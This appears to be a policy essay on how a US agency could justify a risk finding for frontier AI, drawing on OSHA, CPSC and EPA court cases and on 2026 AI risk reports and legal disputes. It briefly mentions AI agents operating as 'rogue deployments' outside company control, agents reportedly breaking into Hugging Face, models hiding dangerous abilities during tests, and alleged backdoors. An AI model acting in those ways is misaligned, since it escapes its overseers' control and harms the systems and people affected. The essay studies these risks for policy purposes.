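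This does not mean METR thought the risk was high. A rating of "very low" can be correct and still lack adequate support, just as OSHA's benzene limit may have been justified even though the Supreme Court struck it down. METR (2026) also reviewed an updated version of the section and still reached that conclusion.

Anthropic published its next report on August 14. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, meaning the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low." The change shows that the company will revise a rating when the evidence gets worse, but it doesn't show how much the risk rose. If "low" meant 1 in 1,000, the risk would have risen a hundredfold if "very low" meant 1 in 100,000,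 but only doubled if it meant 1 in 2,000.

The August report also disclosed a gap in Anthropic's filters that should stop Claude from helping anyone make a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not cover chats with contractors for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are probably less dangerous than the general public, so the added risk may have been small. But any estimate made in those months that assumed complete coverage was wrong about exposure, and outsiders had no way to know.

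In November METR reviewed the August report and concluded that it had understated how much Anthropic's AI research was accelerating. This matters for the rating because any assessment of current models goes out of date sooner when research is faster.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and of the risk of a "rogue deployment," in which agents operate without the company's knowledge or control. A single outside assessment of all four companies is closer to what a regulator would need than a separate report from each. But the study covered only February 16 to March 16, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than four months later.

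As risk characterizations, these reports resemble OSHA's 1978 statement that the benefits of its benzene rule were "likely to be appreciable," though the reports contain far more evidence about the models than OSHA had about low doses of benzene. The 1983 committee accepted qualitative conclusions, but an agency that used one as a risk finding would still have to explain what "low" means and why that level is or is not acceptable.

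### Individual risk, expected deaths and the chance of catastrophe

An agency that had an agreed probability would still have to decide how to express the risk. Suppose that AI adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an event that kills one million Americans. This invented figure illustrates how much the choice of measure can matter.

A 0.1% yearly chance of an event that kills a million people gives 1,000 expected deaths a year. Among about 342 million Americans, each person's yearly risk is 1 in 342,000. Over 45 years, the career length OSHA uses, the risk is about 1 in 7,600. The chance that AI causes at least one such event in those 45 years is about 4.4%.

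The table compares this with the benzene deaths that the 1978 limit would have prevented, according to the industry's own curve.

| Measure | Hypothetical AI risk | Benzene, on the industry's curve |
|---|---|---|
| Individual risk over 45 years | 1 in 7,600 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| Expected deaths | 1,000 a year | One every three years |
| Chance of an event that kills a million people, over 45 years | 4.4% | None |

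Benzene poses nearly four times the individual risk of the hypothetical AI hazard, but the AI hazard has 3,000 times the expected deaths. If an agency applied OSHA's benchmark of 1 in 1,000 over a career, the AI risk would be well below it. The yearly chance of the event would have to be about 0.76% to reach the benchmark.

Individual risk looks small here because the calculation averages the deaths over the whole country. If the same 1,000 expected deaths a year all occurred in a city of eight million people, each resident's risk over 45 years would be about 1 in 180, far above the benchmark. Individual risk is a sensible measure for deciding whether a particular job is too dangerous, but it was not designed for a disaster that poses a small risk to everyone.

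A different weakness of expected deaths as a measure is that it treats a million deaths once in a thousand years as equal to 1,000 deaths every year. Hospitals could cope with 1,000 deaths a year, but a million at once might overwhelm them and cause further deaths that the estimate leaves out. The chance of catastrophe captures this concern, but it counts an event that kills one million people the same as one that kills 100 million.

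The choice of measure depends on what the law is meant to protect, so arithmetic cannot settle it, and the 1983 committee would have placed it under risk management. An agency would be more credible if it chose the measure before seeing the estimates.

The probability will also be uncertain. When forecasters estimated the chance of a major outbreak in 2028, the middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. If the 0.1% in the example were equally uncertain, expected deaths would range from 50 to 10,000 a year, and individual risk over 45 years from about 1 in 150,000 to 1 in 760. All of OSHA's beryllium estimates were above its benchmark, but here whether the risk exceeded the benchmark would depend on which estimate was used.

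The method of averaging might also change the estimate. If nine experts put the yearly chance at 0.01% and a tenth puts it at 1%, the median is 0.01% but the mean is about 0.11%, more than ten times as high. The mean is the natural choice for calculating expected deaths, but here one expert determines most of it. SaferAI's human experts produced a similar pattern, with an average above the middle half of the distribution.

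### Whether these probabilities can guide policy

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They considered three ways to justify such an estimate and found none adequate for guiding policy.

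An inductive estimate relies on similar past events, as when an insurer uses accident records to price a driver's policy. No such record exists for human extinction caused by AI, and comparisons with the extinction of animal species or with earlier technologies leave out the features that make people worry about AI. A deductive estimate relies on a theory of how the event happens. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they understand orbits and know roughly how many asteroids there are of each size, but nobody has a comparable theory of advanced AI.

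That leaves subjective estimates, which rest on forecasters' judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that skill at predicting elections or wars may not carry over to very rare events, and that nobody can check whether it does. Even a century without a catastrophe would favor an estimate of 0.01% a year over one of 1% a year by a factor of only 2.7.

Existing forecasts support this criticism. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The groups spent months exchanging arguments and barely converged.

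A reply in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that governments have often had to act on dangers before anyone could calculate the risk reliably, so the lack of a good probability does not by itself justify waiting. The federal record gives this some support. The FAA's rule against single failures does not require a probability estimate, and the government spent money on biodefense without a published estimate of how often terrorists would attack.

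The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor argued against relying on a particular kind of number, and the history shows that governments can act without one. The disagreement is about how much a government should do on such weak evidence. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, requiring a company to report incidents would do little harm, while banning a technology could do a great deal. A policy like a ban therefore needs a much better estimate to justify it.

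Narayanan and Kapoor have since concentrated on policies that would help whichever forecast is right. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* recommended resilience, meaning better defenses and a greater ability to recover from harm. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan repeated that advice in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) and called for institutional reform. They expect AI to improve quickly and take seriously that it may automate AI research, but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. Resilience is attractive partly because people can see its value without knowing the probability of extinction. A government with a limited budget would still need some idea of which harms are most likely before deciding what to make resilient.

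Murray and colleagues, who favor numerical estimates, argue that a specific number is easier to prove wrong than a word like "significant." If a model predicts a tenfold increase in cyber damage and no increase appears, someone has to find the mistake. SaferAI adds that publishing each parameter lets experts see exactly where they disagree. Both arguments are persuasive for ransomware, which happens every week, but much weaker for extinction, since no one would be left to correct the estimate.

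Estimates of near-term misuse therefore deserve more trust than estimates of extinction, though some deserve more than others. The ransomware model draws on past attacks and a rough theory of the steps an attack requires, and researchers can compare its results with next year's losses. Estimates for an epidemic started with AI help can draw on laboratory trials and knowledge of how diseases spread, but there is almost no record of similar attacks. Forecasts of extinction have to assume what systems that don't exist yet will be able to do, what goals they will have, and that humanity will fail to stop them.

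An agency could assess cyberattacks or epidemics without settling the argument about extinction. The million-death event in the example would kill about 0.3% of Americans. Its probability depends on laboratory skills, access to AI and the number of people who want to cause an epidemic. All of these are very uncertain, but researchers can study each one now.

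## What courts have required of an agency's risk finding

An agency with an estimate of AI risk would still have to defend it in court, because companies that must pay to comply with a new rule often sue. Judges decide what the statute allows, check that the agency followed the required procedure, and ask whether its evidence and reasoning support its finding, but they do not redo its scientific work. They have struck down findings based on elaborate dose-response models and upheld others based on little more than accident counts.

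### Two standards of review

Congress often specifies how closely courts should examine an agency's findings. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 and the Consumer Product Safety Act both require substantial evidence, meaning enough relevant evidence in the whole record for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion. Judges must consider the evidence against a finding as well as for it. But reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same studies, so a court may uphold a finding it would not have made itself.

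Courts review most other rules under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies act. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) describes the test from *State Farm*, a 1983 Supreme Court case about the government's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. A rule normally fails if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts its evidence, or reached a result too implausible to be explained by expertise or a difference of opinion.

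Courts disagree about how much the two standards differ. In *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), the Fifth Circuit treated substantial evidence as the stricter standard, requiring a "harder look" at the agency's work. In a 1984 banking case, Antonin Scalia, then a D.C. Circuit judge, wrote that both standards require the same factual support. Challengers can often choose among courts. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, for example, they can file in the D.C. Circuit or in the circuit where they live or have their main place of business.

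The Supreme Court rarely finds that an agency acted arbitrarily. It did so in 13% of the 64 cases since 1982 in which it decided the question, according to a count cited in *Dodging Chevron's Redux* (Bolinder 2026). Lower courts may be less predictable. Another study Bolinder cites found that judges appointed by Democrats were far more likely to uphold liberal agency decisions than conservative ones, and the reverse for judges appointed by Republicans.

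The substantial-evidence standard is also less demanding than its name suggests. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that an expert's testimony could be substantial evidence even though the expert had refused to disclose the private data behind it. *The Brave New World of Administrative Law* (Wildermuth, 2026) notes that many critics thought the decision required too little of the agency. The case concerned one person's disability benefits, and a court might well require more before accepting undisclosed data as the basis for a national rule.

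### What Benzene allowed

The Benzene plurality put the burden on OSHA to show that long-term exposure to 10 ppm of benzene more likely than not posed a significant risk. The harm itself can be unlikely. OSHA can show that a worker probably faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, even though that worker will probably survive.

In a part of the U.S. Supreme Court opinion that only Burger and Stewart joined, Stevens wrote that OSHA did not need "anything approaching scientific certainty." The 1970 Act requires OSHA to use the best available evidence, so courts should allow it some leeway at the limits of scientific knowledge. OSHA could use cautious assumptions that risked protecting workers too much rather than too little, as long as "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported them. An assumption can meet that test even if other reputable scientists reject it.

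Stevens also suggested a way to correct an imperfect estimate. If OSHA set the limit at 5 ppm, it could still require employers to monitor the air and give medical tests to workers exposed to lower levels. The results would show whether the agency's assumptions were sound and, if not, give it evidence for a lower limit. Employers could also move unusually susceptible workers away from the exposure before they suffered permanent damage. Monitoring works well when harm appears gradually or in a few people at a time, but it helps much less when the first clear sign of a mistake would be a catastrophe.

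OSHA's ban on skin contact with liquid benzene, part of the same rule, went beyond this leeway. OSHA had assumed that small doses cause cancer and that enough benzene passes through the skin to matter. The appeals court noted that the only expert on the subject had described a simple test that would settle the question of absorption, and held that OSHA should have obtained the answer before imposing the ban. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because OSHA had not found a significant risk from skin contact, and did not decide whether OSHA had to run the test.

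Bolinder explains that in a 2009 decision on broadcast indecency, the Court accepted that ignoring readily available data can make a rule arbitrary, but held that an agency need not produce unobtainable evidence. An agency with a gap in its evidence therefore needs to explain why it could not get the missing data.

### A precise estimate from unrepresentative data

In 1982 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) banned urea-formaldehyde foam insulation from homes and schools. Installers pumped the foam into walls, where it gave off formaldehyde gas. CPSC found that the foam posed unreasonable risks of cancer and of irritation to the eyes, nose and throat. It conceded that the ban could not stand unless the evidence supported both findings.

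CPSC based its cancer estimate on measurements from 1,164 insulated homes, which averaged 0.08 ppm of formaldehyde, and a study in which 103 of 240 rats developed nasal cancer after breathing an average of 14.3 ppm. It used a computer model to extrapolate from the rat results to the levels in the homes, and estimated that living in such a home for nine years added a cancer risk of between zero and 51 in a million.

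The Fifth Circuit rejected the estimate mainly because 827 of the 1,164 homes belonged to people who had complained about the foam. Those homes may have had unusually high formaldehyde levels, and CPSC never explained why it had not measured a random sample. In a Canadian study, insulated homes whose owners had made inquiries averaged 0.020 ppm more formaldehyde than homes without the foam, while randomly selected insulated homes averaged only 0.006 ppm more. The study did not account for the age of the foam, which strongly affects how much gas it releases, but the difference is large enough to support the court's concern about the sample.

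The court's criticism of the rat study is less convincing. It wrote that if 20 more or 20 fewer rats had developed cancer, the estimate would have changed "drastically." With a linear dose-response curve, the estimate would have changed by only about a fifth, which hardly matters in a range that starts at zero. CPSC's model was more complicated, so the effect could have been larger. The court's stronger objection was that CPSC had based a precise estimate of human risk on a single experiment.

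The industry cited 11 studies, covering about 10,000 workers in all, that found no statistically significant increase in cancer. The court did not accept these as proof of safety, because studies of that size would probably miss a risk of 51 in a million, which is only about half an extra case among 10,000 people.

For irritation, CPSC relied on a National Academy of Sciences committee's conclusion that somewhat less than 20% of people might react to 0.25 ppm. The court called this finding worth "exactly nothing" for the case because the concentration was well above the level in most insulated homes, the committee had not said how severe the reactions would be, and "less than 20%" could mean almost any number. The last objection also applied to the estimate of "up to 51 in a million," which could mean no risk at all.

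The judges accepted that the foam appreciably raised formaldehyde levels and that the complaints identified "a real problem." They also said CPSC had to predict the likelihood of injury "at least in general terms," so a rougher estimate from a random sample might have fared better than a precise one from homes whose residents had complained.

CPSC asked for a rehearing, arguing that the court had made significant factual and legal errors. According to CPSC's *Ban On UFFI Lifted*, Solicitor General Rex Lee chose not to appeal to the Supreme Court but told the commission that his decision did not reflect disagreement with the ban's merit.

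### Asbestos as an emergency and as a permanent rule

OSHA's evidence on asbestos was much stronger. The agency had 11 studies of about 53,000 workers, and estimated that cutting the limit from 2 to 0.5 fibers per cubic centimeter of air would prevent 64 deaths per 1,000 workers over a 45-year career. In November 1983 it lowered the limit through an emergency standard, which let it skip the usual public comment. The 1970 Act allows this only if workers face a "grave danger" and the standard is necessary to protect them.

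In *Asbestos Information Association/North America v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (1984), the Fifth Circuit reviewed an emergency limit on workers' exposure to asbestos. OSHA had to replace the emergency standard within six months, so the court considered only the deaths it would prevent in that time. OSHA estimated 80, and the judges used OSHA's own data to reduce this to about 40. OSHA had attributed 57 of the 80 to drywall construction, where about three quarters of the workers already breathed less asbestos than the new limit allowed. The judges also thought that studies of long exposures were a speculative basis for estimating the effect of six months.

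The court was willing to treat 80 deaths as a grave danger and did not rule out that fewer would be enough. But OSHA had justified the standard by citing 80 deaths, and courts judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave at the time. OSHA had lost Benzene partly because of this principle.

The standard also failed because OSHA had not shown that it was necessary. Existing rules required respirators for the heaviest exposures, and some of these respirators cut the amount of asbestos a worker breathed a hundredfold. OSHA had not calculated how many of the deaths it could prevent by enforcing those rules.

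The judges also emphasized that they were not rejecting risk assessment, and said a court could accept one more readily after the public had commented on it. OSHA had at first given the court only seven favorable expert reviews of its estimate, and supplied the unfavorable ones after the industry revealed that they existed.

OSHA then completed a full rulemaking and adopted a permanent limit. In *Building & Constr. Trades Dep't, AFL-CIO v. Brock* (1988), as summarized by the Environmental Law Reporter, the D.C. Circuit upheld the significant-risk finding and OSHA's use of a 45-year working life, but found that other parts of the standard lacked support. The hazard was the same as in 1983, but the legal test had changed from grave danger over six months to significant risk over a career, and the industry had been able to challenge the estimate before OSHA relied on it.

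### How specific the finding must be

By 1989 OSHA had issued only 24 standards for individual substances and three general health standards under its normal rulemaking procedure. It tried to move faster by considering 428 substances in a single rule. It left the limits for 51 unchanged, raised one, and tightened or introduced limits for the rest. For most of these it relied on recommendations from a private association of industrial hygienists and stated, with little analysis of each substance, that the new limit would reduce a significant risk.

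Industry groups objected that OSHA had not shown the new limits were needed, while the AFL-CIO, a labor federation, thought some were too weak. The Environmental Law Reporter's *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992) reports that the Eleventh Circuit found the standard unsupported by substantial evidence. OSHA could put many substances in one rule, but it needed evidence of significant risk for each. The Eleventh Circuit (1992) called "mere conclusory statements" inadequate. It vacated the whole standard, which restored the limits OSHA had adopted in 1971.

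A year later, in American Dental Association v. Martin, the Seventh Circuit upheld most of a rule that also covered many kinds of workplace. OSHA required health care employers to protect staff from hepatitis B, HIV and other bloodborne infections, and estimated that this would prevent about 200 deaths a year. Dentists argued that OSHA should have measured the risk in dental offices separately. Judge Richard Posner wrote that OSHA did not have to assess every kind of workplace, since the viruses spread in the same way and the dentists had not shown that their staff were safe. The court set aside the rule for workplaces the employer does not control, such as patients' homes.

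The two rulings are consistent because one rule grouped workplaces that share a hazard, while the other grouped different chemicals. A needle that carries hepatitis B is dangerous in a hospital or a dental office, so evidence of the risk in one is relevant to the other. Evidence that one solvent damages the liver is of little use in judging the risk from a different chemical.

Manufacturers made an objection like the dentists' to OSHA's lockout rule for machine repairs. Those in industries with few recorded repair injuries wanted to be exempt. OSHA answered that anyone repairing a machine that might start unexpectedly is in danger, whatever the industry, and the D.C. Circuit accepted this in 1994.

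The same court had returned the rule to OSHA three years earlier because OSHA claimed it could choose almost any level of protection between doing nothing and requiring everything industry could afford. The judges worried that Congress could not constitutionally give an agency so much discretion. They upheld the rule once OSHA had explained what limited its choices.

The Fifth Circuit, which had rejected the foam ban and the emergency asbestos standard, upheld OSHA's finding that grain dust explosions pose a significant risk. But it sent the requirement to clean up dust once it reached 1/8 inch back to OSHA for more work on whether companies could afford it.

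### Contrary evidence

Chloroform forms in drinking water when utilities disinfect it with chlorine. Following its default assumption for carcinogens, EPA had set its health goal for chloroform at zero. While EPA was revising its rules in 1998, a panel of scientists it had convened concluded that chloroform would not cause cancer below a certain dose. EPA accepted this and considered a goal of 300 parts per billion, but kept the goal at zero, saying it needed to consult further.

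The Environmental Law Reporter's *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000) explains that the Safe Drinking Water Act required EPA to use the best available evidence. The D.C. Circuit held that EPA could not set aside its own scientific conclusion because later work might change it, and EPA afterwards removed the zero goal from its regulations. EPA lost because it kept its cautious default assumption after deciding that the evidence had overcome it. The default itself was probably not the problem, since the same court had upheld EPA's limits for several other carcinogens in drinking water in 1992.

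A court upheld OSHA's limit on ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilize equipment, against a much broader challenge to the agency's evidence. OSHA had lowered the limit from 50 ppm to 1 ppm. It estimated from experiments on rats that a career of exposure at the old limit would cause 63 to 109 extra cancer deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with 1.2 to 2.3 at the new one. Small studies of Swedish workers had found more leukemia than expected, and other research had found damaged chromosomes in people exposed to the gas.

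An association of companies that used ethylene oxide criticized each study. The Swedish workers were few, for instance, and some had also handled other chemicals. In Public Citizen v. Tyson (1986), the D.C. Circuit agreed that individual studies had weaknesses but upheld OSHA's finding because the studies supported one another and OSHA had addressed the criticisms. By contrast, CPSC's only evidence that formaldehyde causes cancer came from rats, and several studies of workers suggested otherwise.

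The court did fault OSHA for leaving a limit on short, intense exposures out of the ethylene oxide rule without justifying the decision. OSHA had proposed the limit but dropped it after the White House budget office objected, and the judges sent the issue back to the agency. An agency therefore has to justify omitting a protection as well as adding one.

The D.C. Circuit followed the same approach in 2017, when it upheld OSHA's new limit for silica dust, which causes lung cancer and the lung disease silicosis. OSHA relied on many studies of exposed workers and had outside scientists review its risk assessment. Industry groups argued that there was a safe threshold above the new limit, that the studies misjudged how much dust workers had breathed, and that OSHA had favored studies that supported its conclusion. OSHA had discussed these arguments at length in the rule and explained why it gave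 some studies more weight. The court held that OSHA had enough support for its choice, without deciding which scientists were right. It ruled against OSHA only on a point raised by unions, finding that the agency had not justified leaving out protection for workers whose doctors recommend removing them from the dust.

### Baltimore Gas and scientific prediction

The Supreme Court dealt with a harder kind of uncertainty in Baltimore Gas (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its reactor licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would never leak into the environment. Nobody had built a permanent repository, and the waste would remain dangerous for many thousands of years, so no experiment could confirm the assumption. An appeals court struck it down, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed.

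Justice O'Connor wrote that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science, as opposed to simple findings of fact. The ruling was narrower than that phrase may suggest. The commission had used the assumption only to make a general estimate of the environmental effects of nuclear fuel, and had openly discussed the chance that the assumption was wrong. It had also overstated some other releases, for example by assuming that certain radioactive gases would all escape before the repository was sealed, which partly offset the optimism about leaks.

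CPSC lost the foam case in the same year, although it had far more data for its cancer estimate than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had for its prediction about nuclear waste. One reason is that the law in Baltimore Gas required the NRC only to consider environmental effects, while CPSC had to prove an unreasonable risk before banning a product. CPSC could also have collected its missing evidence by measuring formaldehyde in randomly chosen homes, whereas the NRC could not have observed a repository for thousands of years.

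### What separated the failures from the survivals

| Rule and year of the ruling | Main evidence of risk | Result for the risk finding or goal |
|---|---|---|
| Foam insulation ban, 1983 | Curve from rats, applied to measurements in homes | Failed |
| Emergency asbestos limit, 1984 | Curve from studies of workers | Failed |
| Limits for 428 substances, 1992 | Mostly a private group's recommendations | Failed |
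| Zero goal for chloroform, 2000 | Default assumption of no safe dose | Failed |
| Ethylene oxide, 1986 | Curve from rats, with support from studies of workers | Upheld |
| Permanent asbestos limit, 1988 | Curve from studies of workers | Upheld |
| Grain dust, late 1980s | Accident records | Upheld |
| Bloodborne infections, 1993 | Estimates of infections and deaths | Upheld |
| Lockout, 1994 | Accident records | Upheld |
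| Silica, 2017 | Curves from studies of workers | Upheld |

Courts have upheld some rules with dose-response curves and struck down others. The agencies that won all had evidence about the particular hazard they were regulating, stated their assumptions openly, and answered the main objections. They could also show that the remedy would reduce the risk they had found. OSHA could not show this for its emergency asbestos standard, because better enforcement might have achieved much of the same benefit.

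These few well-known cases cannot show how often agencies win. They also do not show that an agency can do without numbers, because OSHA still had accident counts for grain dust and machinery. None of the ten rules dealt with a catastrophe that had never happened. In Baltimore Gas, the closest case, the commission assumed that a harm would not occur when deciding how to license reactors. It was not trying to prove that the danger was large enough to justify a new rule.

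### Deference on law and on facts since 2024

In Benzene, whether the 1970 Act requires a significant-risk finding was a question of law, and how many workers would die from exposure at 10 ppm was a question of fact. The Supreme Court's recent decisions have greatly reduced the deference courts give agencies on questions of law, but have changed much less about how courts review agencies' factual findings and policy choices.

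From 1984 to 2024, under the Chevron doctrine, courts accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in Loper Bright (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may give weight to an agency's view if they find it persuasive. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to do what is "appropriate" or "reasonable." The court then decides how far that discretion extends and whether the agency has used it sensibly.

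OSHA can argue that the 1970 Act's phrase "reasonably necessary or appropriate" gives it some discretion. It would still have to find a significant risk, because that requirement comes from Benzene's reading of the same words. OSHA can no longer expect courts to defer to its view of whether the Act covers a new kind of hazard.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic and political significance must also point to clear authorization from Congress. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in 2023 when it blocked the cancellation of about $430 billion in student loans. In Learning Resources v. Trump (2026), it held that a law on economic emergencies does not let the president impose tariffs. Wildermuth reads that decision as a sign that the doctrine will last, and expects more disputes over what Congress has delegated. If an agency loses such a dispute,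 the quality of its risk assessment is irrelevant.

The Court's decisions on how agencies reason from facts have been less consistent. In Ohio v. EPA (2024), it suspended a federal plan to reduce ozone pollution that crosses state lines. EPA had assumed that every state in the plan would take part when it worked out which pollution controls were cost-effective. Commenters asked whether the controls would still make sense if some states dropped out, and several states did drop out after winning court orders. EPA replied that the plan could continue in the remaining states, but five justices held that it had not explained why the controls would still be justified there.

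Justice Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, thought EPA's reasoning was clear enough, since its cost calculations did not appear to depend on the number of states. Bolinder argues that the decision did not make review stricter, because the majority found no explanation rather than a poor one. That is a fair reading of the majority opinion, but the justices disagreed about whether EPA had given an explanation, so an agency would be unwise to leave judges to infer an important assumption.

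A year later the Court was more lenient. In FDA v. Wages & White Lion (2025), it unanimously upheld most of the reasoning behind the Food and Drug Administration's refusal to approve certain flavored e-cigarettes, and stressed that judges must not substitute their judgment for the agency's. It also said that an agency changing its position must admit the change, give reasons, and consider people who have relied on the old policy. An agency that replaces a long-standing default assumption would presumably have to do the same. Wildermuth finds no clear signal in these cases about how demanding the Court will be in the future.

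Seven County (2025) is the strongest recent support for deference to agencies' scientific judgment. A federal board approved a proposed railroad in Utah after writing a report of more than 3,600 pages on its environmental effects. The D.C. Circuit rejected the approval because the board had not said enough about the oil drilling and refining that the railroad might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed and told lower courts to give agencies substantial deference on such reports. It cited Baltimore Gas and included judgments about what counts as "significant" among the decisions that deserve the most deference.

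Even under Seven County, judges decide for themselves what the statute means by a "detailed" report, but defer to the agency on how much detail a particular project needs. The environmental law in that case requires only a report, not a particular conclusion. The 1970 Act lets OSHA regulate only if it finds a significant risk and supports that finding with substantial evidence, so OSHA could not count on as much deference.

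## Whether an agency could make a finding about frontier AI today

No federal agency is responsible for deciding whether frontier AI is dangerous enough to regulate. Several offices test models, but none has a statute like the 1970 Act, which specifies what OSHA must find before it can issue a workplace standard. An agency that wanted to regulate frontier AI would have to establish its authority to do so before defending its evidence.

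### Federal testing without power to regulate

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the main federal body that tests frontier models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that develops voluntary standards. CAISI can report that a model is good at hacking, but it can't make the developer change the model or delay its release. It also has no statute of its own. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish but would not by itself let it regulate anyone.

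President Trump expanded federal testing, also on a voluntary basis, with an executive order on June 2, 2026. He asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).

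The White House finalized its testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Companies can agree to join an unpublished program, but a regulator could hardly base a binding rule on one, because the public has to be able to comment on the rule and judges have to be able to review it. A second order and an industry accord followed on September 29. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

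Existing safety statutes are poorly suited to frontier AI. OSHA protects employees at work, so it could not easily write a rule to protect hospital patients from hackers. The Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates consumer products, and a court might not count an AI model used by a criminal gang as one. Since courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of its own statute, either agency would take a considerable legal risk by regulating these hazards.

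Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in an Energy Department testing program before release, or pay at least $1 million a day. The department would use the results to advise Congress on permanent rules. It would not have to find a significant risk before requiring the tests, because the duty depends on the computing power used to train the model.

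A House bill from July 2026 comes closer to requiring a finding. It would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026), and an agency using that power would presumably have to explain why a particular model was risky enough. Other proposals deal more with who should test AI and who should regulate it. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House draft that would also write existing federal programs into law. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell released a framework with a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

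### Cautious assumptions and the 2025 science order

An agency writing a finding now would also have to follow the May 2025 executive order "Restoring Gold Standard Science." Under the order, agencies should rely on highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions only when the law requires it or the assumptions are otherwise pertinent to the decision. They must disclose uncertainties and publish the data and models behind influential findings, with exceptions for national security and confidential business information.

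The order can't take away the leeway the Benzene plurality gave OSHA to make cautious assumptions, and companies can't sue to enforce the order. But agency staff have to follow it, so an assumption that a court would accept might never appear in a published rule.

It is hard to decide which assumptions about AI count as highly unlikely. Investigators can check the assumption that every criminal uses the best available model against real attacks. But there is no agreed probability for the assumption that a model may hide a dangerous ability during tests, and a critic who calls it far-fetched has no better estimate. The order puts a senior political appointee in each agency in charge of handling alleged violations, so the appointee could decide whether such an assumption counts as highly unlikely. An agency could protect itself by publishing a central estimate and then showing how much each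 cautious assumption changes it.

### The Pentagon's finding about Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has already formally found a risk that a frontier AI model would refuse to do what the military wanted.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Defense Department came to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow any lawful use. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products,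 and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk. He signed the formal designation on March 3.

Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, gave the government's rationale in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press and a question one of its executives had asked about Claude's use in an operation.

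Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It won in California on August 27 and lost 2–1 in the D.C. Circuit on September 25.

| Issue | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who might interfere, under the statute | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| The broadest kind of interference covered | To "subvert" a system | To "manipulate" a product |
| Anthropic's inability to reach a model already in use | Undercut the alleged risk | Left a risk, since Anthropic trains each new version |
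| Less intrusive measures | The record did not discuss any | The department could choose a clean break |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department was using it. The department and its contractors also tested each new version before approving it. By then the government had largely dropped its claim about remote access and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future update. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining ground was its distrust of Anthropic. Lin held that an open disagreement over contract terms was not the covert sabotage the statute describes.

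Lin also found that the official reasons looked like a pretext. Michael's memo was dated one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Department regulations required the intelligence under secretary to write the risk assessment, but Michael held a different post. Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

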